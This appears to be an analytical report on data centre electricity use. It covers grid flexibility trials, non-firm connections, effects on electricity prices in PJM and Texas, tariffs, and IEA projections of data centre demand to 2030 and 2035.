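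Operators can avoid some swings with software. Choukse and colleagues' program, Firefly, gives the chips pointless calculations whenever their power starts to drop. It slows training by less than 5%, but it wastes electricity. If a chip runs at full power for 80% of the time and at a fifth of full power for the rest, filling the gaps completely raises its electricity use by 19%. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes similar "gap filling" on a large training cluster, so the method works at scale. According to Nvidia, its newer chips can also limit how fast their power changes and keep it above a minimum.

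### Batteries in data centres by 2030

The IEA expects data centres to have 20 to 25 GW of large batteries by 2030, up from about 5 GW in 2025. These figures exclude uninterruptible power supplies, which it expects to grow by more than 100 GW. Spencer and colleagues write that most of the large batteries will be in the United States, although their figure for that country, 10 to 12 GW, is about half the total. Utilities and other companies there will have more than 90 GW of batteries on the grid.

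These figures measure power, not stored energy. At full output, 25 GW of one-hour batteries would supply 25 GWh, while 25 GW of four-hour batteries would supply 100 GWh. The IEA doesn't say which duration it expects, so its projection shows how large a swing the batteries could absorb but not how long they could support the grid.

The agency also mentions a data centre operator's recent contract for the largest battery project ever by energy capacity, four times the size of the previous record-holder. It doesn't name the operator, but the description matches Google's agreement with the utility Xcel Energy, announced in February 2026, for an iron-air battery in Minnesota built by Form Energy. That battery would deliver 300 MW for 100 hours, or 30 GWh. It is meant to cover several days of weak wind or sunshine, and a much smaller battery could smooth training cycles just as well.

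### Trials of flexible data centres

A data centre can cut its demand without a battery by slowing its chips, postponing work or sending it elsewhere. Emerald AI, an American company, makes software called Conductor that does this when a utility asks. It has tested the software with EPRI's DCFlex programme, in which utilities and technology companies try out flexible data centres.

*Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (2025) reports a trial on a cluster of 256 Nvidia chips at an Oracle data centre in Phoenix. On two days in May 2025, when local utilities expected high demand, software cut the cluster's power to 25% below its average and held it there for three hours. It reduced and restored the power over 15 minutes each time and avoided a surge afterwards.

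A later trial in London tested faster and longer cuts. *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* (Williams, Colangelo and colleagues, 2026) describes five days of tests on 96 newer Nvidia chips with a total draw of 130 kW. EPRI and the British grid company National Grid sent the cluster 22 requests, some without warning. One simulated the surge in demand when millions of viewers switch on kettles during a break in a football match, and another simulated a sudden loss of generation after a lightning strike in 2019. In the lightning test, the cluster cut its power by about 30% within 40 seconds. In other tests, it held cuts of 10% to 40% for two to ten hours. The cluster met all of its power targets, of which there were more than 200, and the most important jobs ran at nearly full speed.

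The same study tested moving work between two Oracle sites, in Virginia and Chicago, each with 80 chips and a 60 kW cluster. When the software limited power in Virginia for three hours, requests moved automatically to Chicago, where power use rose by 3.1 kW, about 5% of the cluster's capacity. The average wait for the first word of an answer in Virginia rose by only about 30 milliseconds. Williams and colleagues call the requests "live", but a testing program generated them. The trial therefore shows that the routing works, but not how customers would react.

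These results are good, but they come from small clusters. The London cluster was less than a seven-hundredth of the size of a 100 MW data centre. It also ran a mixture of jobs, some of which could wait, whereas one huge training job may occupy an entire site and leave no lower-priority work to slow down. Employees of Emerald AI, Nvidia and Oracle co-wrote the study, and all three companies would benefit from faster grid connections. Varun Sivaram of Emerald AI, one of the co-authors, also reviewed the IEA's report.

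### How much demand could move

*Rethinking Load Growth*, a February 2025 study by Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University, gives the most optimistic estimate of what flexibility could achieve. It compared hourly demand in 22 US grid regions with the highest demand each region already serves. The existing system had room for about 76 GW of new demand if the new customers gave up 0.25% of their annual electricity use. That equals switching off completely for 22 hours a year, though in practice most cuts would be partial and spread over more hours. The study did not test whether particular power lines could carry the extra load, so it doesn't show how much new demand any one site could add.

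Ember's *Data centre flexibility is drawing attention*, published in October 2026, is much more pessimistic. The think tank estimates that only about 3% of the world's data centre capacity will be able to shift its demand by 2030. Shifting it would cut peak electricity demand by less than 0.6% in seven of the nine markets it examined. About 87% of capacity will run cloud services, company software and trained AI models, which have to respond to users immediately.

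Norris and colleagues calculated how much demand the grid could accept if new customers were flexible, while Ember estimated how many data centres could be flexible by moving their computing. A site can also meet Duke's condition with batteries or generators, without slowing its chips, and Ember agrees that these offer more potential. Ember's 3% may also be too low, because the trial in Virginia and Chicago shifted the kind of work that Ember treats as hard to move, although Chicago could take the work only because it had spare chips. Ember's *Data centres for grids* notes that data on the sector are limited and that its analysis uses assumptions from other research.

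### Non-firm connections

Grid planners usually treat a data centre as a "firm" customer, which means the grid must be able to supply its full demand even on the worst day of the year. A non-firm connection lets the grid operator reduce supply at specified times. In return, the site may be able to connect before the utility has finished, or even started, the upgrades that a firm connection would require.

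Suppose a 500 MW data centre wants to connect to a line that can always spare 300 MW and can spare the full 500 MW in all but 50 hours of the year. A firm connection for all 500 MW would have to wait for a new line. With 300 MW of firm supply and 200 MW of non-firm supply, the site can open now and lose at most 10,000 MWh a year, or 0.23% of what it would use at constant full power. To keep all its chips running during cuts, it would need 200 MW of batteries or generators, and the batteries would have to last as long as the longest cut.

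The IEA recommends that grid operators explore such connections. Williams and colleagues note that a FERC order of December 2025 led some grid operators to revise their rules for non-firm service. ERCOT has considered faster connections for Texas sites that agree to cut their power use, according to Energy Central's *‘Rapid Explosion’ of Data Centers Causes Planning Struggles in Texas*. But Trabish (2026) reports in *Data centers are ready to negotiate flexibility for speed* that utilities and developers were still looking for common operating guidelines as of June 2026.

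A contract for flexible operation needs to specify the level from which a cut is measured. EPRI found that the hyperscale sites it studied used an average of 75% of their grid connection capacity, so an average site could meet a required 25% cut from full capacity without reducing its use. The Phoenix trial avoided this problem by measuring from the cluster's actual use. A planner also needs to know that the cut will happen every time, because the utility will not have built the equipment to meet demand without it.

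### The cost of idle chips

Many developers object that AI chips are too expensive to leave idle. Cleanview's revenue estimate implies that AI data centres earn roughly $1,140 to $1,370 per megawatt-hour, about 20 times what large customers pay for electricity in the cheapest states, so a normal electricity discount would not persuade an operator to switch off its chips.

Faster access to power is worth far more. If a 1 GW site cut its use by a quarter for 50 hours a year, it would lose 12,500 MWh of computing, or about $14 million to $17 million in revenue. Opening a year earlier would bring in $2 billion to $2.4 billion, on the same assumptions as for onsite gas plants. The developer would gain more than it lost even if the cuts lasted ten times as long.

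An operator can reduce the loss further by slowing its least important work first, as in the London trial. This helps less when customers want more computing than the company can supply, because the cluster has no quiet period in which to catch up, so postponed work displaces other work. Batteries avoid the loss entirely, but only while their charge lasts.

The objection is stronger after the site has opened, because the developer has already gained the time and each request to cut power only costs it money. A utility would therefore need a contract with large penalties, or direct control of the site's supply, to rely on the promised cuts. Developers will want a limit on the hours of cuts, since a site that expected 50 hours and got 1,000 would lose around $300 million in revenue a year.

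## Studies of the effect on electricity prices

A data centre that cuts its use at peak times also reduces the number of power plants and lines that other customers help to pay for. The IEA says new data centres can raise those customers' bills where supply is tight, as many people fear, but can also lower prices where a system has spare capacity.

Household electricity prices rose faster than general inflation between January 2019 and December 2025 in the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea. In the United States, they roughly kept pace with inflation until 2024, then rose more than twice as fast as inflation in 2025, according to *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States* (Rivera Rivota, Weigelt and colleagues, 2026). Google's charitable arm helped to fund this literature review from Columbia University.

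### How new demand can lower or raise prices

The cost of building power plants and networks usually makes up 40% to 60% of an electricity system's total costs, and it hardly changes with the amount of electricity customers use. Suppose a utility sells 10 TWh a year. It has fixed costs of $500 million, and fuel and other running costs of $50 per MWh, so its average price is $100 per MWh. A data centre then opens and uses 1 TWh a year. If the existing plants and lines can serve it, the average price falls to

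($500 million + 11 million MWh × $50) ÷ 11 million MWh = $95.45.

If the utility has to add plants and lines that cost $80 million a year, the average rises to $102.73. At $50 million a year, the average would stay the same, because the new customer would cost as much to serve per MWh as the existing ones.

| Case | Yearly cost ($ million) | Sales (TWh) | Average price per MWh |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
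| Before the data centre | 1,000 | 10 | $100.00 |
| Existing plants and lines are enough | 1,050 | 11 | $95.45 |
| New plants and lines, site uses 1 TWh | 1,130 | 11 | $102.73 |
| New plants and lines, site uses half of that | 1,105 | 10.5 | $105.24 |
| New plants and lines, site never opens | 1,080 | 10 | $108.00 |

The last two cases show the risk of a site requesting more capacity than it uses. Data centres draw power fairly steadily, averaging 75% to 90% of their own peak, which should help to spread fixed costs. But operators often reserve more capacity than they need at first, so their actual peak can be far below what the utility built for. The unused capacity can also keep other customers waiting for a connection.

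In a competitive wholesale market, prices can rise even if the utility builds nothing, because the most expensive plant needed in each hour sets the price paid to every plant. If the data centre's demand raised that price by $5 per MWh, buyers of the original 10 TWh would pay $50 million more, mostly to owners of plants that were already running.

### PJM's capacity auctions

The clearest evidence of higher prices comes from PJM, whose grid covers all or part of 13 states, including Virginia, and the District of Columbia. PJM buys electricity and also pays power plants to commit to being available in a future year. It accepts the cheapest offers first and pays every successful plant the same price.

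That price rose from $28.92 per megawatt per day for the year starting in June 2024 to $269.92 for the following year. It then reached a temporary cap in three auctions in a row. The latest was in July 2026 and covers the year from June 2028. According to PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026), the cost was

138,318 MW × $325 × 365 days = $16.4 billion.

Even so, PJM bought 6.8 GW less than it needed to meet its reliability target. It says the shortfall won't necessarily cause blackouts, but it will have smaller reserves and a greater risk of blackouts.

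Monitoring Analytics, the independent company that monitors PJM's market, estimates what the auctions would have cost without existing and forecast data centre demand. Its president, Joseph Bowring, told the trade publication Utility Dive that data centres accounted for $6.3 billion, or 38%, of the cost of the July auction and $29.4 billion of the combined cost of the last four. By this estimate, the July auction would have cost about $10.1 billion without data centres, so they raised its cost by 62%.

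Most of the extra cost comes from data centres that haven't been built yet. Utility Dive reported that in the previous auction, in December 2025, unbuilt sites accounted for $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion that the monitor attributed to data centres. The IEA warns that PJM's forecasts may include duplicate or speculative projects, and PJM has already lowered its forecast of demand in 2026.

The monitor's estimate is good evidence that the auctions would have been cheaper without data centres, but data centres were not the only cause of the shortage. Removing the same amount of any other demand would have lowered the price just as much. New power plants have waited years to connect to the grid, and PJM changed its rules to give some gas plants less credit for their capacity. PJM blames both data centre demand and supply chain problems for its shortfall. The estimate may be somewhat too high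 if lower prices would have led owners to close some old plants.

High prices are meant to attract new plants, but new and upgraded ones supplied only 525 MW in the July auction, so for now customers are mostly paying more for existing plants. PJM held the auction 23 months before the delivery year instead of the usual three years or more, which left little time to build. *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026), published by the state of New Jersey, adds that uncertainty about data centre demand and PJM's own reforms discourages investors.

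In *Continued High PJM Prices Show Need to Better Manage Data Center Load*, the environmental group NRDC treats the whole $16.4 billion as a cost to consumers. PJM cautions against this, because some suppliers own their plants or have separate contracts, which shield them from the auction price.

Capacity is also only part of the cost of wholesale power in PJM, which rose from $43.5 billion in 2024 to $67 billion in 2025, according to figures in Utility Dive. Energy accounted for about $14 billion of the increase and capacity for about $8 billion. Data centres affect energy costs, but so do gas prices and weather. Capacity will make up a larger share of the cost in 2026, because customers still paid the old capacity price of $28.92 for the first five months of 2025. PJM scheduled its next auction for December 2026, according to the American Public Power Association.

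### Statistical studies of past prices

Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (LBNL) and the consultancy Brattle found in 2025 that US states with growing electricity demand tended to have below-average price increases. The IEA compared 2019 with 2024 in US states, EU countries, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, and found no clear link between growth in demand and growth in prices. *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026), by the consultancy E3, notes that LBNL's results differ for the PJM region. LBNL has since extended its data to 2025 in *Retail Electricity Price Trends and Drivers* (2026).

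These comparisons can't show what data centres caused, because developers may choose states where they expect power to stay cheap. Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026), in *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, tried to solve this problem using the length of interstate highway planned in each state in 1947. Fibre-optic cables often follow highways, so the plan helps predict where data centres were built, and recent electricity prices can't have influenced the plan. They found that 10% more data centre capacity lowered household prices by about 0.4%.

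Watten and colleagues calculate that data centres lowered the average household's electricity price by 6% between 2019 and 2024, and they attribute this to 160% growth in capacity. On the roughly logarithmic scale they use, however, 160% growth would lower prices by about 4%, and a 6% fall would require nearly fivefold growth.

The highway method has weaknesses. Planned highway length predicts data centre growth only moderately well, though a statistical test that allows for this still clearly ruled out a price increase. A bigger concern is that states with long highways may differ in other ways that affect electricity prices. The study adjusts for population and economic output, but other differences may remain. Separately, two of the three authors work at EPRI, which serves the electricity industry.

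The data end in 2024, before PJM's higher capacity prices reached customers in June 2025. Watten and colleagues warn that limits on new supply could reverse the effect. The result is therefore a better guide to the past decade than to the next few years.

Studies of smaller areas, by contrast, have found price increases. According to E3, Daniel Yue and Yiyang Zeng of Georgia Tech found a small average increase in retail rates across a subset of US counties after the first data centre arrived. E3 says that estimating the effect of today's large clusters will take more research. Alvarez, Argente and colleagues (2026), in *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI*, also found increases some years after data centre growth. Their data run from 1995 to 2020, so the effect is not specific to AI. Rivera Rivota and colleagues cite evidence that wholesale prices near data centres rose by up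 to 20% compared with areas more than 150 miles away.

Both sets of results can be right. A cluster of data centres can overload local lines and raise prices for customers nearby, while its payments towards fixed costs lower the state average.

Other causes explain many of the largest increases. Rivera Rivota and colleagues report that wildfire costs add about 4 cents per kilowatt-hour to prices in California, and that payments for rooftop solar power add as much as 2.5 cents. Household prices in Florida rose by 1.2 to 3.2 cents after the 2024 hurricanes. Yearly US investment in local poles and wires grew by 160% between 2003 and 2023, mainly to replace old equipment and protect the network from storms. Natural gas generates 43% of the country's electricity, so its price affects bills almost everywhere.

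Charles River Associates' *Retail rate trends in the US* (2026) concludes on similar grounds that, with one exception, data centres did not trigger increases in retail rates. Rhodium Group's *Caught in the Current* (2026) also finds that growing demand has coincided with lower prices nationally, but it finds that planned data centres have already raised prices in PJM and worsened shortages of grid equipment.

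The argument that critics wrongly blame data centres for higher electricity prices is strong for the years up to 2024. It is weaker for 2025, when inflation-adjusted prices rose in Virginia and Texas after earlier declines. These states have more data centres than almost any others, but a single year's increase could have other causes.

### Models of wholesale prices

Some researchers instead model which power plants would run with and without data centres. *Processing Power* (Kay, Reaser and Taylor, 2026), a Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas working paper, does this for every hour from 2021 to 2025. They estimate that data centres raised US wholesale prices by 2% to 6% on average. By 2028 the increase could reach 20% with moderate construction, or 50% if developers build everything proposed and use it heavily.

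This method separates the effect of data centres from the effect of changes in fuel prices, because both versions of each hour use the same fuel costs. But it leaves out grid costs, and for past years it assumes the same power plants would have existed without data centres. Higher prices normally encourage companies to build plants or keep old ones open, so the long-run effect should be smaller. Kay and colleagues also had to estimate the capacity of about a third of the sites.

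A 2% to 6% increase in wholesale prices is consistent with the finding that retail prices fell. If wholesale energy made up 40% of a household's bill, the increase would add only 0.8% to 2.4% to the total, and sharing fixed costs among more customers could reduce the bill by more than that.

*Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (Zhou, Xia and colleagues, 2026) uses a model in which new plants and lines can be built. The researchers added 371 announced Texas data centres, with a total capacity of 38.9 GW by 2030. In the model, household costs between May and October rose by 1.64 cents per kWh, or about $16 a month for a home that uses 1,000 kWh. Higher wholesale prices accounted for 1.12 cents and new transmission lines for 0.52. With weather from other recent years, the total ranged from 1.28 to 2.26 cents.

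The Texas scenario probably assumes too much construction. About 30.9 GW of the capacity isn't operating yet, and at the model's usage rates it would draw roughly 28 GW, about half the growth the IEA projects worldwide by 2030. But scaling down the plans reduces the price effect less than one might expect. With only a quarter of the announced capacity, wholesale prices still add 0.67 cents.

In March 2026, prices for electricity to be delivered in Texas up to 2030 were fairly flat. The IEA takes this to mean that traders expect supply to keep up with demand, partly because they doubt that developers will build every project in the queue. Few people trade contracts for the later years, so those prices are a weak guide.

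### Ireland and the rest of Europe

The IEA's comparison of European electricity prices doesn't show whether data centres raised prices in Ireland, where they use about a fifth of the electricity. It doesn't separate the effect of data centres from the effects of gas prices, taxes and subsidies, all of which changed sharply during the 2022 energy crisis. In many EU countries prices rose while demand was flat or falling, perhaps because high prices led customers to use less.

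Ireland is more useful as an example of how costs are shared. The IEA lists the direct cost of connection as the only charge for new data centres there, while those in PJM also pay for some upgrades elsewhere on the grid. Irish regulators increasingly require large new users to locate next to power plants. This adds supply, but a site that generates its own electricity may pay less towards the cost of the network, leaving other customers to cover more of it.

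### Tariffs, minimum payments and pledges

In the example of the 10 TWh utility, a contract could require the data centre's owner to pay the $80 million a year for new equipment whether or not the data centre opens. Other customers would then pay no more than $100 per MWh in any of the cases. Many regulators are trying to get closer to this result.

Regulators or utilities in 24 US states have approved or proposed some mix of deposits, minimum payments for up to 20 years and fees for leaving early. Virginia's new tariff applies from January 2027 to customers above 25 MW with a load factor of more than 75%. In Canada, Hydro-Québec has proposed charging data centres above 5 MW about twice what large customers pay now. Legislators in Georgia considered banning utilities from passing data centre costs on to other customers, but settled for more flexible protections.

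The IEA expects such rules to protect utilities better than households. Minimum payments may be too low to cover the cost of the new equipment, and they may not apply to data centres that connected earlier. Tariffs also have little effect on wholesale prices. In the Texas model, making data centres pay for all the new lines would save households at most 0.52 of the 1.64 cents.

New supply near the data centres would help more. When Zhou and colleagues allowed new gas plants there in their model, the increase fell to 0.92 cents, mostly because wholesale prices rose less. This smaller increase depends on developers getting turbines at a reasonable price. If the local plants cost 50% more to build, the model adds nearly as many transmission lines as before.

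In March 2026, seven technology companies, including Google, Meta and Microsoft, signed a voluntary, non-binding White House pledge to protect other electricity customers from the costs of their data centres. They can do so by paying for grid upgrades or buying additional generation.

Bowring says companies can't keep the pledge under PJM's current rules. The auction sets one price for everyone, so a data centre can pay its own bill in full and still raise everyone else's. Bowring wants data centres to contract for their own generation, and PJM to hold separate auctions with 15-year contracts for those that can't. Other customers would then no longer pay for forecasts that prove too high.

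Bowring is much more critical than the IEA and accuses PJM of acting "like it's business as usual". In July PJM was preparing one extra auction to buy about 6.8 GW. Under the plan with the most support, both utilities and data centres could ask for this capacity, so the auction wouldn't fully separate the costs.

It is too early to judge these measures by their effect on bills. Virginia's tariff has not started, and any new plants that the pledge leads to will take years to build.

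### The IEA's three principles

The IEA proposes three principles for policy:

1. Governments and grid operators should actively manage data centre projects and the investment in electricity supply they need. This includes better forecasts, shorter queues, faster permits and a fair division of costs.
2. They should reward flexibility, for example by connecting data centres sooner if they agree to cut their use when supply is tight.
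3. They should remove barriers to using AI in the energy sector, such as a lack of data and digital skills.

The price evidence supports the first principle more strongly than the others. PJM's customers are paying billions of dollars because of data centres that developers may never build, so better forecasts could save them money. Planning also affects costs in the Texas model. When gas plants could go only on existing sites, building power lines as well as plants and batteries cost $4.5 billion a year, compared with $16.7 billion for plants and batteries alone.

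The evidence for rewarding flexibility is less direct. PJM buys capacity to meet peak demand, so a data centre that reliably stopped drawing power at those times would reduce the shortage. The IEA calculates that existing electricity systems could accommodate all the new data centres it expects by 2035 if they were flexible for 0.1% to 1% of the hours in a year. This is an estimate of available capacity, not a measured effect on prices.

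None of the price studies tests the third principle. AI can help utilities find failing transformers and carry more power on existing lines, which could lower grid costs. But the IEA notes that many regulated utilities earn a return on what they spend on equipment, so they have a financial reason to build new lines even when software would be cheaper.

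## Projections to 2030 and 2035

Spencer and colleagues project data centre electricity use under four cases. In the central one, the Base Case, use rises from 485 TWh in 2025 to 945 TWh in 2030 (rounded to 950 in the report's text). That would be around 3% of world electricity demand.

### The four cases

The Base Case follows current trends in AI and investment but accounts for the shortages of equipment and grid connections. In the Lift-Off Case, people and companies adopt AI faster, and manufacturers and grid operators gradually overcome the shortages. In the Headwinds Case, AI companies struggle to make money, investment falls, and local opposition and power shortages delay new sites. Trade restrictions or higher interest rates could have a similar effect.

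The High Efficiency Case keeps the Base Case's demand for AI services but assumes that developers use smaller and more efficient models and that more AI runs on phones, cars and other devices. These changes would lower data centres' electricity use, but the devices would use more electricity, offsetting part of the saving.

| Case | Use in 2030 (TWh) | Growth a year, 2025–2030 | Use in 2035 (TWh) | Growth a year, 2030–2035 |
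| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lift-Off | 1,008 | 15.8% | 1,637 | 10.2% |
| Base | 945 | 14.3% | 1,193 | 4.8% |
| High Efficiency | 868 | 12.3% | 1,013 | 3.1% |
| Headwinds | 833 | 11.4% | 942 | 2.5% |

The four cases for 2030 are closer together than their names suggest. If data centres' electricity use kept rising by 69 TWh a year, as it did in 2025, it would reach 830 TWh in 2030, almost exactly the Headwinds figure. If it kept growing by 17% a year, it would reach 1,063 TWh, more than in the Lift-Off Case. None of the cases therefore describes a real slump, such as companies cancelling most of their orders after a fall in AI shares, or growth speeding up in percentage terms.

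The High Efficiency Case is also cautious about gains in computing efficiency. It lowers total electricity use in 2030 by 77 TWh compared with the Base Case, but only 34 TWh of that saving comes from computing equipment. This cuts computing energy by less than 5%, although the industry's energy use per task has been falling tenfold a year. The other 43 TWh comes from cooling and other overheads, largely because companies close their own inefficient server rooms and move to bigger sites.

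### Growth in the Base Case

The Base Case implies average growth of

(945 ÷ 485)^(1/5) − 1 = 14.3% a year.

The Base Case growth rate is lower than the 17% of 2025, but electricity use rises by more each year, by an average of 92 TWh compared with 69 TWh in 2025. Grid planners have to ensure there is enough supply to meet this larger annual increase.

Electricity use at AI-focused data centres is projected to triple, from 155 TWh in 2025 to about 465 TWh in 2030. That is growth of 25% a year, half the 2025 rate. Use at all other data centres is projected to grow by 40% over the five years, according to a slide by Kauf, or by 45% if calculated by subtracting 465 TWh from the projected total of 945 TWh. Both figures imply growth of 7% to 8% a year, faster than the 5% to 6% in 2025, so the expected slowdown in total growth comes entirely from AI-focused sites.

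The slowdown at AI-focused sites follows from the number of chips manufacturers are likely to ship. In the Base Case, annual accelerator shipments in 2030 are 2.2 times those of 2025, in line with Omdia's forecasts, and companies add around 20 GW of AI servers a year by then. Shipments growing 17% a year can't sustain 50% growth in electricity use for long, because the number of servers already running rises every year and some new servers only replace old ones.

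### Why the agency kept its forecast

The IEA left its Base Case unchanged because it thinks shortages will stop companies from building everything they want to before 2030. It acknowledges that booming investment and more planned projects seem to justify a higher forecast. It expects the shortages to ease after 2030, and says data centre electricity use could then exceed its projections.

Because the wait for a grid connection can last five to ten years, most data centre electricity demand in 2030 must come from projects that already have a connection, are near the front of a queue, or generate their own power.

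The memory shortage is a weaker argument against growth beyond the Base Case. If manufacturers equip 25 GW of AI servers a year, the most that current memory production allows, and each gigawatt uses 5.3 TWh a year including cooling, as in the earlier example, the servers added from 2026 to 2030 would use about 590 TWh in 2030. That total counts half a year's use for servers that arrive in 2030. It is well above the Base Case's 465 TWh, even if operators had switched off every AI server they were running in 2025. New memory factories should also raise the production limit after 2027.

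The $3.9 trillion of investment that the Base Case requires between 2026 and 2030 does not look hard to reach either. If the five large technology companies kept spending at their 2026 rate of $715 billion a year, their spending would equal more than nine-tenths of it. Some of that money goes to other things, but the Base Case still leaves little room for the five to increase spending after 2026, or for anyone else to spend much, unless prices keep rising.

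The agency's reasoning depends mainly on access to power. The onsite gas plants that developers have built or started in the United States could alone exceed the low end of the agency's worldwide range for 2030. On this evidence, the Base Case is more likely to be too low than too high, as long as investors keep paying.

In the Base Case, growth in data centre electricity use falls to about 50 TWh a year after 2030, even though the agency expects shortages to be easing by then. One likely reason is that the model relies on industry shipment forecasts that cover only five years. The agency labels the 2035 figures as exploratory in its data tables, and it mentions the possibility of an even higher case after 2030 but doesn't quantify it.

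### What the regional figures assume

The United States and China account for nearly four-fifths of the growth to 2030 in the Base Case.

| Region | Use in 2025 (TWh) | Use in 2030 (TWh) | Growth a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 224 | 426 | 14% |
| China | 117 | 277 | 19% |
| Europe | 72 | 114 | 10% |
| Middle East | 1.7 | 3.0 | 12% |

Growth in data centre electricity use is projected to slow in the United States from 22% in 2025, and to speed up in China from 15%. The projection for China is bold. China is building large clusters of AI chips, but Spencer and colleagues also report that senior officials, including the president, have warned against building too many data centres, and that developers have cancelled many projects.

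For Europe and the Middle East, the Base Case projects less growth than policymakers and developers are aiming for. The European Commission wants to triple the European Union's data centre capacity within five to seven years, but the Base Case has capacity in Europe as a whole growing by only about 60% by 2030, from 17 to 27 GW. Developers have proposed almost 10 GW in the Middle East, where the Base Case includes just 0.7 GW of total capacity in 2030. Underestimating capacity in the Middle East would hardly affect the projected world total, since even an extra 5 GW would use only about 20 TWh a year.

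### The April 2025 forecast after one year

The Star reported in April 2025 that the IEA expected data centres to use 945 TWh in 2030. The Base Case in the 2026 data tables has the same figure. The agency says it updated the case, so the changes either cancelled out or did not affect the 2030 total.

Steady growth in data centre electricity use from 415 TWh in 2024 to the projected 945 TWh in 2030 would have meant 476 TWh in 2025. The agency estimates that use reached 485 TWh, 2% more. That is less than the 498 TWh implied by the highest case it published in 2025, in which use triples by 2030. The projection is close so far, but this is a weak test of a six-year forecast, because even very different growth paths are only about 20 TWh apart after one year.

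The other cases have changed more than the central one. Tripling from 415 TWh would have brought electricity use to about 1,245 TWh in 2030, but the Lift-Off Case now reaches 1,008 TWh, nearly a fifth less. The IEA explains that physical shortages and local opposition have made very fast growth less likely in the next few years.

For 2035, PV Tech's *AI data centre demand to ‘more than double’ by 2030* reported that use could differ from the central projection by as much as 45% and reach 4.4% of world electricity demand. In the 2026 tables, the Lift-Off Case for 2035 is 37% above the Base Case. For the Headwinds Case, at the bottom of the range, *Energy and AI* projected that use would level off at about 700 TWh, whereas the new figure is 942 TWh. The 2026 report calls this case "largely unchanged", which is hard to reconcile with an increase of a third. The range for 2035 is now narrower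 at both ends, although the agency stresses how uncertain that period is.

### The November 2026 projection

According to Euronews, the IEA's *World Energy Outlook 2026*, published on 19 November, projects in its Stated Policies Scenario that data centres will use roughly 1,000 TWh of electricity in 2030. This scenario includes policies that governments have firmly developed, even if they are not yet in force, but does not assume that governments will meet all their pledges (Evans, 2026, *IEA: ‘Largest energy shock in history’ is ‘turbocharging’ electrification*).

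The scenario covers the whole energy system, so it is not simply an update of the Base Case. Its central figure of 1,000 TWh is about 6% above the April projection and almost the same as April's Lift-Off Case, though the figure is rounded and the true increase could be somewhat smaller or larger than 55 TWh. It implies growth of 15.6% a year from 2025. Evans writes that the outlook's main scenarios changed little from the previous year, despite the energy crisis caused by the war in the Middle East, so the higher figure for data centres is not part of a general upward revision. The agency's central figure had risen within seven months, as the investment figures suggested it would.

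### Forecasts of much faster growth

In November 2025, Gartner forecast that data centres would use 980 TWh in 2030, close to the IEA's figure. But if the 26% growth Gartner expects for 2026 continued each year, they would use about 1,420 TWh in 2030.

Some forecasts are several times higher than the Base Case. *AI's Power Requirements Under Exponential Growth* (Pilz, Mahmood and Heim, 2025), a study for the American research institute RAND, extrapolates from the recent growth in the supply of AI chips and calculates that AI data centres could need 68 GW of capacity by 2027 and 327 GW by 2030. If they used 60% of the 2030 capacity on average, as the IEA's and Epoch AI's figures for 2025 suggest, AI alone would use about 1,700 TWh a year, compared with 465 TWh in the Base Case.

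The 2027 figure is still possible. The AI chips sold as of 2025 need about 30 GW, and two more years of production, at the limit set by memory supply, would add around 50 GW, not counting cooling. Reaching 327 GW by 2030 would be harder. It would take 86 GW of new capacity a year between 2027 and 2030, roughly three times what the current memory supply can equip, as well as the power plants and lines to supply it.

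Forecasters who expect very rapid progress in AI think companies would pay for this growth. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that a single cluster of AI training chips could need 100 GW by around 2030. Running constantly, it would use 876 TWh a year, nearly as much as all data centres in the Base Case. Aschenbrenner argued that the United States has enough natural gas to power it and that the main obstacles are permits and regulation, which a determined government could remove.

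This argument is stronger for the years after 2030 than for 2030 itself. If AI systems could do a large share of skilled work, their owners could outbid almost any other customer for electricity, and high prices would eventually lead manufacturers to build new turbine and chip factories. But an AI company can outbid other buyers much sooner than total supply can grow.

### Past overestimates

Jonathan Koomey, one of the IEA's reviewers, has spent much of his career correcting forecasts that were too high. In 1999 Peter Huber and Mark Mills predicted in Forbes that computers and the internet would use half of American electricity within a decade. Koomey and his colleagues showed at the time that the article's estimate of the internet's existing use was far too high, and the prediction failed badly. Even in 2024, data centres used less than 5% of US electricity.

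The 2010s are a better comparison with the present, because demand for computing did soar. Masanet, Shehabi, Koomey and colleagues (2020) found in *Recalibrating Global Data Center Energy-Use Estimates* that the amount of computing in the world's data centres rose by 550% between 2010 and 2018, while their electricity use rose by only 6%. Servers became more efficient, operators ran more work on each one, and companies moved their computing from small server rooms to large, well-run sites. Koomey, Das and Schmidt (2025), in *Electricity Demand Growth and Data Centers*, recall earlier scares about electricity demand and urge planners to be cautious about forecasts of rapid growth.

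Data centres can't repeat all of their earlier savings. In the Base Case, computing equipment's electricity use rises from 352 TWh in 2025 to 732 TWh in 2030. If every site in the world cut its overheads to reach a PUE of 1.1, about the level of the best sites today, total use in 2030 would still be 805 TWh, two-thirds more than in 2025. Companies' own data centres now account for less than a quarter of the total, so moving their work elsewhere would save less than it did before. More efficient chips and models could still reduce electricity use substantially, but use grew by 16% in 2024 and 17% in 2025 even though both improved very quickly.

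The Base Case starts from server shipments, so Koomey's warning applies less to it than to connection queues, where one company can request the same power several times. The Base Case's weak point is that it relies on a forecast of shipments for 2030, and chip buyers could cut their orders quickly if AI earned less than they hoped.

The forecasters disagree about whether chip supply can keep growing by the same percentage each year. RAND's extrapolation assumes it can, while the IEA assumes shortages will hold it back until about 2030. They also disagree about demand. Aschenbrenner expects AI to become valuable enough to justify almost any investment, whereas the cautious view is that efficiency gains or disappointing revenue will eventually slow the growth in electricity use, as efficiency gains did in the 2010s. Figures for chip shipments and AI revenue in 2027 should show fairly early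 which view is more accurate.

### Carbon emissions

Spencer and colleagues expect data centres' emissions to double to around 350 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2035, about 2% of the electricity sector's total. A year earlier, according to The Star, the agency expected them to grow from 180 to 300 million tonnes by 2035. Projected electricity use in the Base Case has barely changed, so the higher figure means the agency now expects more of the power to come from gas and coal.

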